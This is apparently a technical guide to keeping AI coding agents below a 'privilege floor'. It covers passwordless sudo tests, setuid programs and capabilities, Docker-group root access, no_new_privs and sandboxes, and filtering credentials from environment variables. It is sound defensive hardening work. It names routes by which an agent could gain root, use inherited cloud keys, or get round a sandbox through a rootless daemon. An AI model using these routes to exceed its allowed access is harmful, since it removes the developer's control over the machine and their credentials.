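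These defaults made sense when the account's only user was the person who had just created the machine. If a coding agent runs under the same account, it gets root too. Deleting the rule on a cloud server can lock the developer out of root because the account has no password. The developer should set a password first, or keep a separate administrator account and remove `sudo` from the agent's account.

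Deleting the rule inside a running container lasts only until the container is rebuilt, so the change has to go into the file that builds it. The build normally runs as root, so that file can install the system packages the project needs and then delete the rule as its last step. If a package is missing later, the developer can open a root shell in the container from the host, which a confined agent cannot do. Later setup steps may restore the rule, so it is worth running the test in a newly built container.

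### What `sudo -n true` tests

The privilege floor's test for sudo uses the program `true`, which does nothing except exit with a success status. According to *sudo(8)*, the `-n` (non-interactive) option stops sudo from prompting for any input, so if the command needs a password, sudo prints an error message and exits.

When sudo runs a program, it passes on that program's exit status, the number a process returns when it ends. For `true` this is 0. If authentication fails, the configuration is faulty or sudo cannot run the command, the status is 1. A result of 0 therefore means that a command ran as root without anyone typing anything. A result of 1 doesn't prove that sudo requires a password, because the other faults also produce it.

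A script should check this number rather than the message. Ubuntu lists the changed password prompt in sudo-rs as the most common cause of errors in automated scripts. The errors occur because those scripts wait for the old wording.

| Situation | Result of `sudo -n true` | Is the result misleading? | Better test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The account has a full `NOPASSWD` rule | 0, the command runs | No. The agent can become root | None needed |
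| The account has a narrow `NOPASSWD` rule that doesn't cover `true` | 1, sudo refuses | Yes. It looks as if no passwordless rule exists | `sudo -k -n -l` lists the rule |
| Every rule requires a password, but the developer typed it in this terminal two minutes ago | 0, the command runs | Partly. It looks like a passwordless rule, but the access is temporary | `sudo -k -n true` fails, which shows that the rules are sound |
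| Nobody has installed sudo | 127, the shell finds no such command | Possibly. The agent may be root already | `id -u` shows whether the account is root |

When used with a command, the `-k` option makes sudo ignore the cached record for that run without deleting it. The option works the same way in sudo-rs, according to docs.rs' *sudo-rs 0.2.13*. It lets a test distinguish a passwordless rule from a recently entered password, so a test of the configuration should include it. But `-k` also hides the fact that the agent can become root while the cached record is valid. A test just before the agent starts should therefore run `sudo -K` to clear the records and then `sudo -n true` from where the agent will run.

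The option `-l` lists the account's sudo rights. By default, the original sudo allows this without a password if at least one of the account's rules on that machine has `NOPASSWD`. If `sudo -k -n -l` prints a list, the account probably has a passwordless rule, and if the command fails, it probably has none. Administrators can change this behaviour with the `listpw` setting, so being certain requires reading the sudoers files. The list also shows passwordless rules for running commands as accounts other than root, which `sudo -n true` cannot detect because it only tries to run a command as root.

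The command `sudo -n -l true` returns 0 if the account may run `true`, but it doesn't show whether running `true` needs a password. An administrator with one narrow passwordless rule and a general rule that requires a password will get 0, although `sudo -k -n true` would fail.

The last row of the table matters most in containers. Many small container images have no `sudo` because everything in them already runs as root. A script that counts any failure of `sudo -n true` as a pass would therefore pass such a container. The script should first check that the user ID is not 0, which is always root's ID.

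Even with `-k` or `-l`, the test can miss passwordless access on machines where sudo accepts a login method that needs no typing, such as a key that another program holds in memory. By default, sudo doesn't try any login method when it runs with `-n`, so the test fails even though an ordinary `sudo` command would succeed with nobody present. The `noninteractive_auth` setting, described in *sudoers(5)*, makes sudo try such methods even with `-n`. An administrator should turn it on for the test if the machine has unusual login arrangements.

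### When a narrow rule is safe

Narrow passwordless rules may be a good compromise, depending on how they are written. For example, a rule could let the agent restart the database on its own but require a person for any other sudo command.

A narrow rule is sound if the caller controls nothing about the command except when it runs. The rule must give the program's full path and all its arguments. The agent must not be able to change the program or the folder that contains it. If it can, as *sudo(8)* explains, there is no way to limit what else it can run. The agent also must not be able to change any file that controls what the program does. The rule for restarting PostgreSQL meets these conditions on a standard installation, where the program and its configuration belong to other accounts, so the worst an agent can do is restart the database at a bad moment.

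A sudo rule with a fixed program and fixed arguments can still grant full root. Suppose the rule lets the agent restart the developer's own application, which runs as root from the project folder. The agent's job is to edit that application's code, so after a restart, whatever it wrote runs as root. The rules file doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't show who can write to the project folder.

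A rule that names a program without arguments is worse, because the caller may add any arguments, which surprises people who read the rule as a restriction. With many common programs, including package managers, editors and language interpreters, a caller who chooses the arguments can run any command as root. To forbid arguments, the rule must end in a pair of empty quotation marks (`""`).

Patterns don't reliably fix this. Sudo joins a command's arguments into one string before comparing them with a rule, and an asterisk in the rule matches spaces, so it can match extra arguments. In the manual's example, a rule meant to let operators read log files whose names begin a certain way also lets them read the file of password hashes. Since version 1.9.10, a rule can use a regular expression that excludes spaces. This works if the expression is correct, but writing out the two or three exact commands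 is easier to check.

Some administrators allow every command except a few dangerous programs. *sudoers(5)* describes such exclusions as "advisory at best", since anyone who may run all other commands has many ways around them. The `NOEXEC` tag, which is more useful, is meant to stop a permitted program from starting other programs, but a program running as root can still overwrite files it should not touch.

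`sudoedit` is a safer way to edit a system file than running an editor as root. It makes a temporary copy of the file, runs the editor on it with the caller's ordinary rights, and then copies the result back. A sudo rule can limit it to one file. The choice of file still matters, because some system files, such as the sudo rules, determine what root runs or who may become root. An agent that may edit the sudo rules can give itself full root access, whereas one that may edit only the login greeting can do little harm.

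Even a sound, narrow rule is an exception to the privilege floor, because it lets a command run as root without a person entering a password. A developer should document it as a small, deliberate exception. The rule is probably worth having for a command the agent needs many times a day. For one it needs once a month, checking and maintaining the rule will take longer than typing a password.

### Objections to requiring a password

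Developers usually turn on passwordless sudo for an agent because the agent got stuck. It runs a command that needs root, sudo prompts for a password, and nobody is there to type it. By default, the prompt times out after five minutes. An agent running overnight may lose time this way or try a series of bad workarounds.

The agent can easily avoid the stall by using `sudo -n`, which fails at once with a clear error if a password is needed. The developer can put this in the instruction file the agent reads when it starts, and can also ask the agent to write down the commands that need root and continue with other work. These instructions are only a convenience, since sudo requires the password whether or not the agent follows them.

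A person then runs those commands. Most projects need only a few, early on, such as installing a compiler or a database. The developer should read each command and run it in a separate terminal, so that the cached record doesn't end up in the agent's session. A command the agent suggests can be as harmful as one it runs itself, so pasting it in unread gains little. But a short list once or twice a week is much easier to read than the constant approval prompts that developers learn to click through. Installing tools in the developer's own folders where possible also helps, because it doesn't need root.

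Removing passwordless sudo doesn't work for every project. Someone developing a device driver or testing an installer needs root every few minutes, and having to enter a password each time would make an agent useless. That work belongs in a disposable virtual machine.

Other developers want to give the agent root for a limited time. They commonly use sudo's `-A` option, which starts a helper program that opens a password window on the developer's screen. The agent can then continue if somebody is at the desk to type the password. But sudo caches the authentication, so one password can authorise several commands unless the cache timeout is 0, which it should be. The window also may not show which command is waiting. And the helper runs under the developer's account, so an agent in the same account may be able to interfere with it.

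The original sudo also has a `NOTAFTER` option, which sets a date and time after which a rule no longer applies. This is useful because most temporary access becomes permanent when people forget to remove it. Until the deadline, the agent still has whatever the rule grants, and if that is full root, it can make changes that outlast the deadline, so a time limit is a reasonable addition to a narrow rule but doesn't replace one.

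The worst solution is to store the password where the agent can read it. This is easy to set up because sudo can accept a password from another program's output. The `sudo -n true` test doesn't detect this setup, which gives the agent the same power as a full passwordless rule. The agent also gets the password, which may unlock other things, such as the user's saved passwords, which the login password normally unlocks on a Mac.

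A more fundamental objection is that typing the password may not be safe either. Malicious code running under the developer's account can tamper with the terminal, shell settings and helper programs, which all belong to that account, and record the next password typed. On this view, asking for a password adds little real protection and may even make things worse by giving malware a password to steal.

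When the agent and the developer share an account, a password prompt will not stop a patient attacker, but it does stop a command that needs root immediately. That covers the agent's own mistakes and planted instructions that simply tell it to use `sudo`. With passwordless sudo, an attacker can get root without waiting or setting a trap, so the prompt never makes root easier to get. The prompt does put the password at risk, because malware can record it as the developer types. A fingerprint reader, which many Macs can use for `sudo`, reduces that risk because malware cannot record a fingerprint the same way, though a developer can still approve the wrong request. The full solution is to run the agent under a separate account that has no `sudo` rights and cannot change the developer's files.

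The final objection is that a password protects almost nothing on a disposable virtual machine without secrets. This is correct, and the privilege floor permits passwordless sudo there. But developers should make that choice separately for each machine, because settings meant for a test machine often end up in a shared setup script, which the next person may run on a laptop.

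## Other programs that grant root, and keeping the agent from executing them

A failed `sudo -n true` shows only that `sudo` would not run a command as root at that moment. A typical Linux machine has a dozen or more other programs that run with root's rights, and may also have background services that carry out requests as root for certain accounts. For example, if a developer has removed every passwordless sudo rule but belongs to the `docker` group, the account passes the sudo test, but an agent running in it can still get root without a password.

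The privilege floor's condition on programs that grant root covers these other routes. Shortening it to "privileged binaries are not user-executable" makes it too vague to test.

### Setuid programs, file capabilities and root services

The standard example of a setuid program is `passwd`, which changes a password. Napier's *Secure Automation* (2004) explains that it needs root's rights because only root can write to `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds users' passwords. Any account can start `passwd`, which runs as root but lets ordinary callers change only their own password. A setgid program runs with the rights of the file's group instead of its owner.

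`su` and `pkexec` are also setuid, but their purpose is to run other commands as another user. According to the Debian Wiki, members of Debian's `sudo` group can run any command through either `sudo` or `pkexec`. `pkexec` uses rules from a separate system called polkit. Those rules can also waive the password, and cleaning up the sudo rules doesn't change them.

Linux can also grant a program part of root's power. The kernel divides that power into units called capabilities, and since version 2.6.24 an administrator can attach them to an executable file. The manual page *capabilities(7)* gives the rule for what a process has after it starts a new program:

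```
P'(permitted) = (P(inheritable) & F(inheritable))
              | (F(permitted) & P(bounding)) | P'(ambient)
```

P is a process's set before the program starts, P' is its set afterwards, and F is a set attached to the file. `&` means intersection, and `|` means union. In an ordinary login session, the inheritable and ambient sets are usually empty, and the bounding set, which is an upper limit, contains every capability. The rule then reduces to P'(permitted) = F(permitted), so the process gets exactly the capabilities attached to the file. If a setuid-root program has no capabilities attached, the kernel treats the file's sets as full, and the process gets every capability.

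Some file capabilities are nearly harmless. `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` lets a program use network ports below 1024, and developers sometimes attach it to an interpreter such as Node so that a test server can use port 80. Others are equivalent to root. `CAP_SETUID` lets a process take any user ID, and `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it bypass file permission checks. The manual page describes `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` as "the new root" because so many of the kernel's checks depend on it.

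A search for privileged files won't find services that run as root, because the programs that send them requests have no special rights. Docker is probably the most common example on developers' machines. Its daemon runs as root and takes requests through a socket that members of the `docker` group can open. Docker's installation guide warns that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user". It adds that membership gives every process in the login session access to the socket, so a coding agent running in that session has access too.

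LXD, another container manager, works the same way. Canonical's *Security* page for LXD advises giving local access only to people one would trust with root. The Debian Wiki describes the `disk` group, which has raw access to the machine's disks, as "mostly equivalent to root access".

### The condition stated exactly

A session meets the condition if no process in it can gain root's user ID, or a capability that amounts to root, by starting a program, and no process in it can use a service that will do arbitrary work as root.

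This test is strict, since `passwd` fails it even though it never gives its caller a root shell. The test covers such programs because a flaw in any of them can give the caller root. In January 2022 the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in `pkexec` that for more than twelve years had let any local account become root. Coding tasks almost never involve changing a password, so blocking `passwd` rarely interferes with them. A program that the work does need can stay available as a documented exception.

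### Reading the mode bits

Every file has a mode, usually written as four octal digits. Distributions normally install setuid programs with mode 4755, and an administrator can restrict one with 4750.

| | 4755 | 4750 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First digit | Setuid | Setuid |
| Owner (root) | Read, write, execute | Read, write, execute |
| The file's group | Read, execute | Read, execute |
| Everyone else | Read, execute | Nothing |
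| As `ls -l` shows it | `-rwsr-xr-x` | `-rwsr-x---` |
| Who can run it | Every account | Root and members of the file's group |

In "not user-executable", "user" therefore has to mean everyone except the file's owner. The `chmod` command, which changes file modes, uses `u` for the owner. Someone who took the phrase literally and ran `chmod u-x` would remove the owner's execute permission, but every other account could still run the program.

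The file's group usually has to change too, because most setuid programs belong to the group `root`. An administrator might create a group called `admins`, assign the program to it with `chgrp`, and then set the mode. The mode has to come last because Linux clears the setuid bit when a file's group changes. If nobody needs the program's special rights, the administrator can remove the setuid bit with `chmod u-s`, and the program then runs with the caller's rights.

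When the agent runs under the developer's account, these changes apply to both of them. The agent inherits the developer's groups, so mode 4750 doesn't stop it from running the program if the developer belongs to `admins`. Once the developer leaves `admins`, neither can run the program, and the developer needs a separate administrator account. The developer must be able to reach that account without the restricted program, so if both `sudo` and `su` are restricted, they will have to log in from the login screen or over SSH.

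Docker documents a partial workaround for the `docker` group. The developer leaves the group, sets a password on it, and opens a Docker-enabled shell with `newgrp` when needed. An agent started from another terminal can't access the socket. But Docker warns that this is not a security boundary against malicious code running as the same user, for much the same reason that a sudo password isn't. Background programs started in that shell also keep their access after it closes.

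### Listing what the agent can run

These commands make an inventory. They have to run under the agent's account:

```
find / -path /proc -prune -o -type f -perm -4000 -executable -print 2>/dev/null
/usr/sbin/getcap -r / 2>/dev/null
id -nG
```

The `find` command lists setuid programs, and `-executable` limits the list to those the current account may run. Replacing `-4000` with `-2000` lists setgid programs. `getcap` lists files with capabilities, whether or not the account may run them, so each result needs a `test -x` check.

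`id -nG` prints the groups of the running process. If given an account name, it prints the account's current memberships instead, which can differ. According to Docker's guide, existing processes keep their old groups, so a developer who leaves the `docker` group has to log out completely, not just open a new terminal.

The group list also doesn't show whether somebody has loosened the Docker socket's permissions. Running `docker info` from the agent's account is a better test, and it only requests information about the daemon. If the command succeeds, the security options it prints should include `rootless`, or the daemon should be running inside a virtual machine.

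An ordinary account can't list the contents of every folder, so an administrator should also run the search as root and keep the result. Napier recommended cataloguing known setuid and setgid programs and regularly auditing for new ones. That advice suits machines where an agent proposes software to install, since any installer that runs as root can add a setuid program.

Upgrades are another reason to repeat the search. A package contains the mode for each of its files, so upgrading the package that contains `pkexec` can quietly restore 4755. On Debian and Ubuntu, *dpkg-statoverride(1)* documents a command that makes the package manager use a different owner, group and mode:

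```
sudo dpkg-statoverride --update --add root admins 4750 /usr/bin/pkexec
```

With `--update`, the command also changes the installed file immediately. The `--list` option shows existing overrides. The `--remove` option deletes an override but doesn't change the file, so an administrator who wants the old mode back has to set it by hand. Other distributions need a different method, such as a script that reapplies the modes after each upgrade. Even on Ubuntu, mode changes can't be applied to every setuid program, because some snap packages are read-only images that contain their own.

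### The no_new_privs flag

Linux can also make setuid ineffective for one session without changing any files. Any process can set the `no_new_privs` flag on itself without being root. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, every child process inherits the flag and no process can clear it. Once the flag is set, starting a program cannot add rights, so a setuid program still starts but runs as the caller, and file capabilities add nothing.

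The `setpriv` program sets the flag and then starts another program, here Claude Code:

```
setpriv --no-new-privs claude
```

Inside the session, `grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status` should show 1. The `find` command will list the same programs as before, since the agent can still start them.

`sudo` also stops working under the flag, even for an account with a full passwordless rule. This protects the session, but `sudo -n true` then fails whatever the rules are. A passwordless rule can go unnoticed until somebody starts an agent without the flag, so the test should also run outside the session.

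Sandboxes often set `no_new_privs` because the kernel requires it before an unprivileged process can install a seccomp filter. Many sandboxes use these filters to restrict the system calls that a process and its children may make. A filter stays in force when a process starts a new program, so without this requirement an ordinary account could run a setuid program under a filter and make chosen operations fail while the program runs as root, which would be dangerous.

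*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that combines seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own file access. It needs neither root nor a privileged helper. On their workstation it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command; they give about 300 for rootless Docker. These are preliminary measurements of their own tool, but a difference that large would matter for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

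The flag does not restrict services that already run as root, such as Docker's daemon, so an agent in the `docker` group can get root through the daemon with or without the flag. On a shared account, the developer's other processes also lack the flag, and an agent that can influence one of them may get it to start a program without the flag. The kernel documentation says the flag can protect a whole account only if everything running under that account has it.

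| | Changing file modes | Setting `no_new_privs` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Every process of the accounts left out | One process and its descendants |
| Who can do it | Root | Any process, for itself |
| Undoing it | Root restores the mode | Impossible in a running session; a new session can start without it |
| Setuid programs installed later | Each needs its own change | Already ineffective |
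| What breaks | The chosen programs | Every program that relies on setuid, setgid or file capabilities |
| On a shared account | Binds the developer too | Binds only the session |

For a shared account, the flag is clearly better, and it requires only a short addition to the launch command. Mode changes are worth adding when the agent has its own account, because they still apply if somebody starts the agent without the launcher.

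### Programs that developers need

Rootless containers are the hard case because they usually need privileged helper programs. Docker suggests its rootless mode for people who don't want a daemon with root privileges. This mode relies on user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets a process appear to be root inside a confined environment while the kernel still treats it as an ordinary account outside. A container usually needs a range of user IDs, but an ordinary account can claim only its own. The helpers `newuidmap` and `newgidmap` assign the range after checking that an administrator reserved it in `/etc/subuid` or `/etc/subgid`. They need setuid or file capabilities to do this, so they fail in a session with `no_new_privs`.

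The developer can avoid much of the conflict by starting the rootless daemon at login. The helpers have then finished before the agent starts, and the agent only sends the daemon requests. Podman, a container tool without a daemon, normally runs the helpers itself and may fail inside the session. Access to a rootless daemon doesn't give the agent root, but the daemon can reach all the developer's files, so the agent can use it to get around a sandbox that hides them.

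Bubblewrap, the sandbox tool that Claude Code and other tools use on Linux, can build a sandbox from user namespaces without any setuid program. When Ubuntu introduced its restrictions on user namespaces, it noted that the namespaces can replace many uses of setuid programs. But they also let ordinary accounts reach parts of the kernel that they otherwise could not, and attackers have repeatedly used this access to exploit kernel flaws, according to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*.

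Ubuntu therefore added a restriction in releases 23.10 and 24.04. It uses AppArmor, a security system that controls programs through profiles, to limit user namespaces to programs whose profile allows them. *Admin Hardening Options*, the documentation of a sandbox for coding agents, explains that this stops bubblewrap from working on Ubuntu 24.04, so the sandbox falls back to Landlock alone, which the documentation describes as much weaker.

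An administrator can add an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap, as *Admin Hardening Options* recommends. That document is a personal analysis without a formal security review, but Ubuntu also describes such a profile as an option for experienced administrators. *Comment 112 for bug 2046844* explains that the profile applies to a program at a fixed path, so a tool that brings its own copy of bubblewrap must install it at a fixed path. Other programs can also start bubblewrap, so the exception is not limited to one agent.

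Installing a setuid sandbox tool such as Firejail also works, but it adds a program that runs as root, and a flaw in that program may expose the whole machine. This risk applies even to well-known tools. In 2026, Ubuntu's *USN-8288-1* announced the fix for a bubblewrap flaw that could let a local attacker bypass sandbox restrictions when bubblewrap was installed in setuid mode.

Turning the restriction off for the whole machine is the easiest response and the worst, since every program regains access to user namespaces. This can also happen unintentionally, as Ubuntu warns that LXD disables the restriction completely while it runs. The command `sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` returns 1 when the restriction is on. Even then, the restriction only reduces the risk from user namespaces, because Qualys has found ways around it in some circumstances.

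The bubblewrap profile is the best of these choices for most developers. If bubblewrap runs without setuid, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains only the account's own rights and would also need a kernel flaw to reach root. Where Landlock and seccomp are enough, a tool such as Sandlock makes the choice unnecessary, but it needs Linux 6.12 or later, and Ubuntu 24.04 originally came with 6.8.

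The same reasoning applies to the rest of the inventory. The priority of each item depends on what else an agent would need to become root, and on whether the work requires the program while the agent is running. Membership in the `docker` group lets an agent become root without exploiting a flaw or entering a password, so it should be removed first, however inconvenient that is.

| Item found | What it is for | What to do |
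| --- | --- | --- |
| `docker`, `lxd` or `disk` group | Containers, raw disk access | Leave the group; use rootless mode or a virtual machine for containers |
| `su`, `pkexec` | Running commands as another user | Block in the session; a person can use them outside it |
| `passwd`, `chsh`, `newgrp` | Managing accounts and groups | Block in the session |
| `newuidmap`, `newgidmap` | Rootless containers | Keep if needed, and start the container daemon before the agent |
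| `fusermount3` | Mounting file systems without root | Block in the session and mount what the project needs beforehand |
| `ping` with `CAP_NET_RAW` | Network tests | Usually safe to leave as a documented exception |

If a setuid sandbox tool is unavoidable, the developer should use it to start the agent rather than let the agent call it. The tool can then use root's rights to build the sandbox and set `no_new_privs` before the agent runs. This doesn't work for harnesses that build a new sandbox for each command, because the harness needs the tool throughout the session.

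### On a Mac

Macs also have setuid programs, including `sudo` and `su`, and `find / -type f -perm -4000` lists them. macOS has neither Linux's file capabilities nor `no_new_privs`. The programs that come with macOS are on a sealed, read-only part of the disk, so even root cannot normally change their modes to 4750.

The nearest equivalent to the flag is the sandbox built into macOS, which Claude Code and Codex can use for the commands they run. macOS refuses to start setuid programs inside the sandbox, so `ps`, which lists running processes and is setuid on a Mac, fails there.

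The group to look for in the output of `id -nG` is `admin`. Docker Desktop runs its daemon inside a Linux virtual machine, so access to the daemon doesn't by itself give root on the Mac, but folders shared with write access are still exposed. Some applications also install services that run as root, often in `/Library/PrivilegedHelperTools`, and a developer can uninstall any that are no longer needed.

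The most effective change on a Mac is to make the everyday account a standard one and keep a second account for administration. Neither the developer nor the agent can then run anything with `sudo` from the everyday account. When an application needs administrator rights, macOS prompts for the second account's name and password.

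## Credentials in environment variables

An agent that cannot become root can still use any cloud key in its environment, often without looking for it. Amazon's command-line tool, for example, reads its key from environment variables automatically. If an agent runs `aws s3 ls` to check whether a test's storage bucket exists, the command signs in with whatever key the agent inherited from the developer's terminal.

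### From a start-up file to a test script

The key usually comes from a single line in a start-up file such as `~/.zshrc` or `~/.bashrc`, which the shell reads when a terminal opens:

```
export GH_TOKEN=...
```

`export` makes the variable available to programs started from the shell. The developer may have added the line years ago for one release script, but a harness started from any new terminal still inherits the GitHub token, as does every command the harness runs.

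Apache's *Secure agent setup*, which documents a framework for agents that handle unpublished security reports, lists this among the three failures it is meant to prevent. The model may never read the variables, but a subprocess it starts can. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* adds that secrets can end up in log lines, error messages and stack traces. For instance, if a test tool prints its whole environment when it crashes, the token goes to the model's vendor as part of the command's output, and perhaps into a log file, even if there is no attacker.

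The best fix is to delete the `export` line and supply the token only to the command that needs it:

```
GH_TOKEN="$(gh auth token)" ./release.sh
```

Only `release.sh` and the programs it starts then get the variable. But many developers have a dozen such lines, some added by installers, and will miss a few, so a filter is worth having too.

### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist removes variables whose names look like secrets and passes everything else. An allowlist starts from an empty environment and passes only the variables on the list.

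Suppose a developer's shell has six variables. `HOME` and `PATH` are ordinary settings. `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` is half of an Amazon key (the other half, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, would be handled the same way). `GH_TOKEN` is a GitHub token. `DATABASE_URL` is a connection string that contains a password, such as `postgres://app:password@db.example.com/orders`. `ORCHID` holds the key to an internal deployment service and is named after the project that built the service.

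The table shows the effect of three filters on this shell. The short denylist is built into Codex and removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The longer one, from *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), adds patterns such as `AWS_*`, `*PASSWORD*` and `*CREDENTIAL*`. The allowlist is the example in OpenAI's *Config basics*.

| Variable | Short denylist | Longer denylist | Allowlist of `PATH` and `HOME` |
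| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `HOME` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `PATH` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `GH_TOKEN` | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Passes | Passes | Removed |
| `ORCHID` | Passes | Passes | Removed |

The longer denylist also misses the two remaining names, because neither contains a word that suggests a credential. The developer could add them, but only after remembering that they exist. Only a name missing from the allowlist would cause an error that somebody notices, and Saltzer and Schroeder make the same argument for fail-safe defaults.

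A denylist can also break tools. Codex's filter removes `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, a performance setting for a text-processing library, because its name contains TOKEN. The filter also removes tokens that tools need. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* describes tools that then report a failed login, with no hint that Codex removed the token.

An allowlist needs some adjustment at first. Bernstein's allowlist omits `HTTPS_PROXY`, which programs use to reach the internet through a company's proxy server, so developers behind such a proxy have to add it. They should check its value first because, as Anthropic mentions in its sandbox documentation, a proxy address can include a username and password. An allowlist checks only names, so it lets through any secret stored under an approved one.

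A denylist is a reasonable default for a vendor, since the vendor can't know which variables each customer's build needs. A developer who knows the project can do better with an allowlist of perhaps ten names.

### Filtering before the harness starts

The standard `env` program can apply an allowlist. Its `-i` option starts another program with an empty environment, plus whatever the command line adds:

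```
env -i HOME="$HOME" PATH="$PATH" TERM="$TERM" LANG="$LANG" claude
```

The `claude-iso` command in *Secure agent setup*, from Apache's Magpie project (formerly airflow-steward), is a ready-made version of the same idea. It passes `HOME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM`, `LANG`, `USER`, `LOGNAME`, `PWD`, `DISPLAY`, the `XDG_*` variables (mostly locations of settings and cache folders) and `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` contains no secret, but it gives programs the location of the SSH agent, which can use the developer's keys on their behalf.

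If a session needs one credential, the developer has to name it and supply it when starting the session:

```
CLAUDE_ISO_ALLOW="GH_TOKEN" GH_TOKEN="$(gh auth token)" claude-iso
```

The permission ends with the session, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. Until then, every command in the session can read the token, including the install script of any package the agent adds. It is therefore safer to do the coding in a session without the token and open a short second session to push the result.

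Apache suggests aliasing `claude` to `claude-iso` so that developers can't forget to use it. Sessions in other projects then also lose credentials they relied on. The alias still seems worthwhile, because the loss is obvious at once and `command claude` bypasses the alias for a single run.

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates several coding agents, builds a separate environment for each one:

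```
passed = (base ∪ extra) ∩ present
```

Here `base` is a fixed list of 35 names, `extra` is a short list for each agent, and `present` is the set of variables that exist in Bernstein's own environment. The base list includes the terminal type, the language, the author's name for Git commits, and the locations of Python and Node. The extra list is `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` for Claude Code, and `OPENAI_API_KEY` plus two related settings for Codex, so neither agent receives the other's key. Of the six variables in the example shell, only `HOME` and `PATH` would pass.

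Bernstein has no option to turn the filter off, and adding a name means editing its source code. Its developers chose this because they thought switching the filter off by accident would do more harm than the convenience is worth. Some of the modules that start agents used to copy the whole environment. A test now checks that every module uses the filter.

The extra list for Gemini, however, includes `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS`, which holds the path of a Google Cloud credential file. If that variable is set and the agent can read the file, the agent has a cloud credential and is below the privilege floor, even though the filter worked as designed.

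### The model provider's key

The harness needs a key or login for the model service, but the commands it runs almost never do. A filter that acts before the harness starts can't give the key to the harness and withhold it from the commands, because the commands inherit whatever the harness received. Bernstein's documentation shows this with a test in which an agent prints its environment and the expected output includes the model key.

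With Apache's wrapper, the developer can leave out `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and let Claude Code use a stored login instead. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code uses the key in preference to a subscription when the variable is set, so removing it can move the cost from the API key's account to the subscription. The stored login is still a credential, but it is kept in a different place.

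The other option is to filter between the harness and its commands, which the harness itself has to do. Codex does this through a group of settings called `shell_environment_policy`. First, `inherit` selects all variables, a small core set, or none. The name filter then removes anything containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, unless `ignore_default_excludes` is true. After that, `exclude` removes further patterns, `include_only` works as an allowlist, and `set` supplies fixed values. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* recommends starting from the core set or from nothing. A configuration for the example shell could be:

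```
allow_login_shell = false

[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "core"
set = { DATABASE_URL = "postgres://localhost/orders_test" }
```

The core set includes `HOME` and `PATH`. The cloud credentials and `ORCHID` disappear, as does `OPENAI_API_KEY` if the shell has one. `DATABASE_URL` is still set for the tests, but it now points to a local test database without a password. This is usually the best way to handle connection strings, because the tests need a database but rarely the real one.

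According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, the default is to inherit every variable and then apply the name filter. Defaults can change between releases, so it's better to set them explicitly. Adding a token to `include_only` doesn't let it through, because the name filter has already removed it. Setting `ignore_default_excludes` to true lets the token through, but `include_only` then has to do all the filtering.

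A project can also set the policy, because Codex reads a configuration file inside the repository once the developer has marked the project as trusted. OpenAI lists the settings this file cannot change, and `shell_environment_policy` is not among them, so a trusted repository can presumably loosen the policy. It's worth reading the file before trusting the project. MCP servers have their own lists of variables, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, and need a separate check.

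The equivalent in Claude Code is to set `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. This removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials, along with any other variable Claude Code recognises as a credential, from the environments of shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers. Claude Code keeps its own copy for calls to the model. It also removes passwords from the addresses of package registries, which a filter on names alone would miss. But this is still a denylist, so it is better to test with a dummy value whether it recognises something like `ORCHID` than to assume it does.

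Claude Code's sandbox has a second mechanism, `sandbox.credentials`, which was added in version 2.1.187, according to the programming blog Arrange Act Assert. The developer lists variables by name, and Claude Code unsets them before each sandboxed command. There is no built-in list, so it protects only the variables the developer names, and it doesn't cover hooks or MCP servers. A `deny` entry in any settings file can't be canceled by another settings file.

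| Filter | Where it acts | Method | Does the model key reach the agent's commands? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apache's `claude-iso` | Before the harness | Allowlist | Only if the developer lets it in for that session |
| Bernstein | Before the harness | Allowlist with extra names for each agent | Yes, unless the harness removes it |
| Codex's `shell_environment_policy` | Between harness and commands | Denylist, allowlist or both | Not with the name filter or a suitable allowlist |
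| Claude Code's scrub setting | Between harness and commands | Denylist | No |

The two positions work well together because an allowlist before the harness removes oddly named variables that a denylist misses, and the harness's own filter removes the model key. The harness still holds that key, so the key remains a documented exception under the strict definition of the floor, though a much smaller one than a key that every install script can read.

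### How a removed variable comes back

Shell start-up files are the most common way for a filtered token to get back into the session. If the harness runs a command in a login shell, the shell reads the developer's start-up files and exports the token again after the filter has removed it. Codex allows login shells by default, which is why the configuration above turns them off. That isn't enough for a Mac user who keeps keys in `~/.zshenv`, because zsh normally reads that file every time it starts. Deleting the `export` line from the start-up file fixes both cases.

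Claude Code's settings files can also set environment variables, under `env`. Claude Code applies these variables however it was launched, and they override values from the shell, so a credential stored there reaches the session despite `env -i` or `claude-iso`. A running session also picks up new values saved to these files. Developers can use the same feature to keep a credential out of the session, since setting `"DATABASE_URL": ""` there replaces the real value with an empty one.

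Changing accounts doesn't necessarily change the environment. Suppose a developer creates an account called `agent`, which has no access to their files, and starts the harness through `su agent` or `sudo -E -u agent`. `su agent` keeps most of the developer's variables, and with `-E` the developer asks sudo to keep them. The agent can't open the developer's credential files, but it has the Amazon key in its own memory, so it fails the floor's third condition. The commands `su - agent` and `sudo -i -u agent` start a fresh login environment instead.

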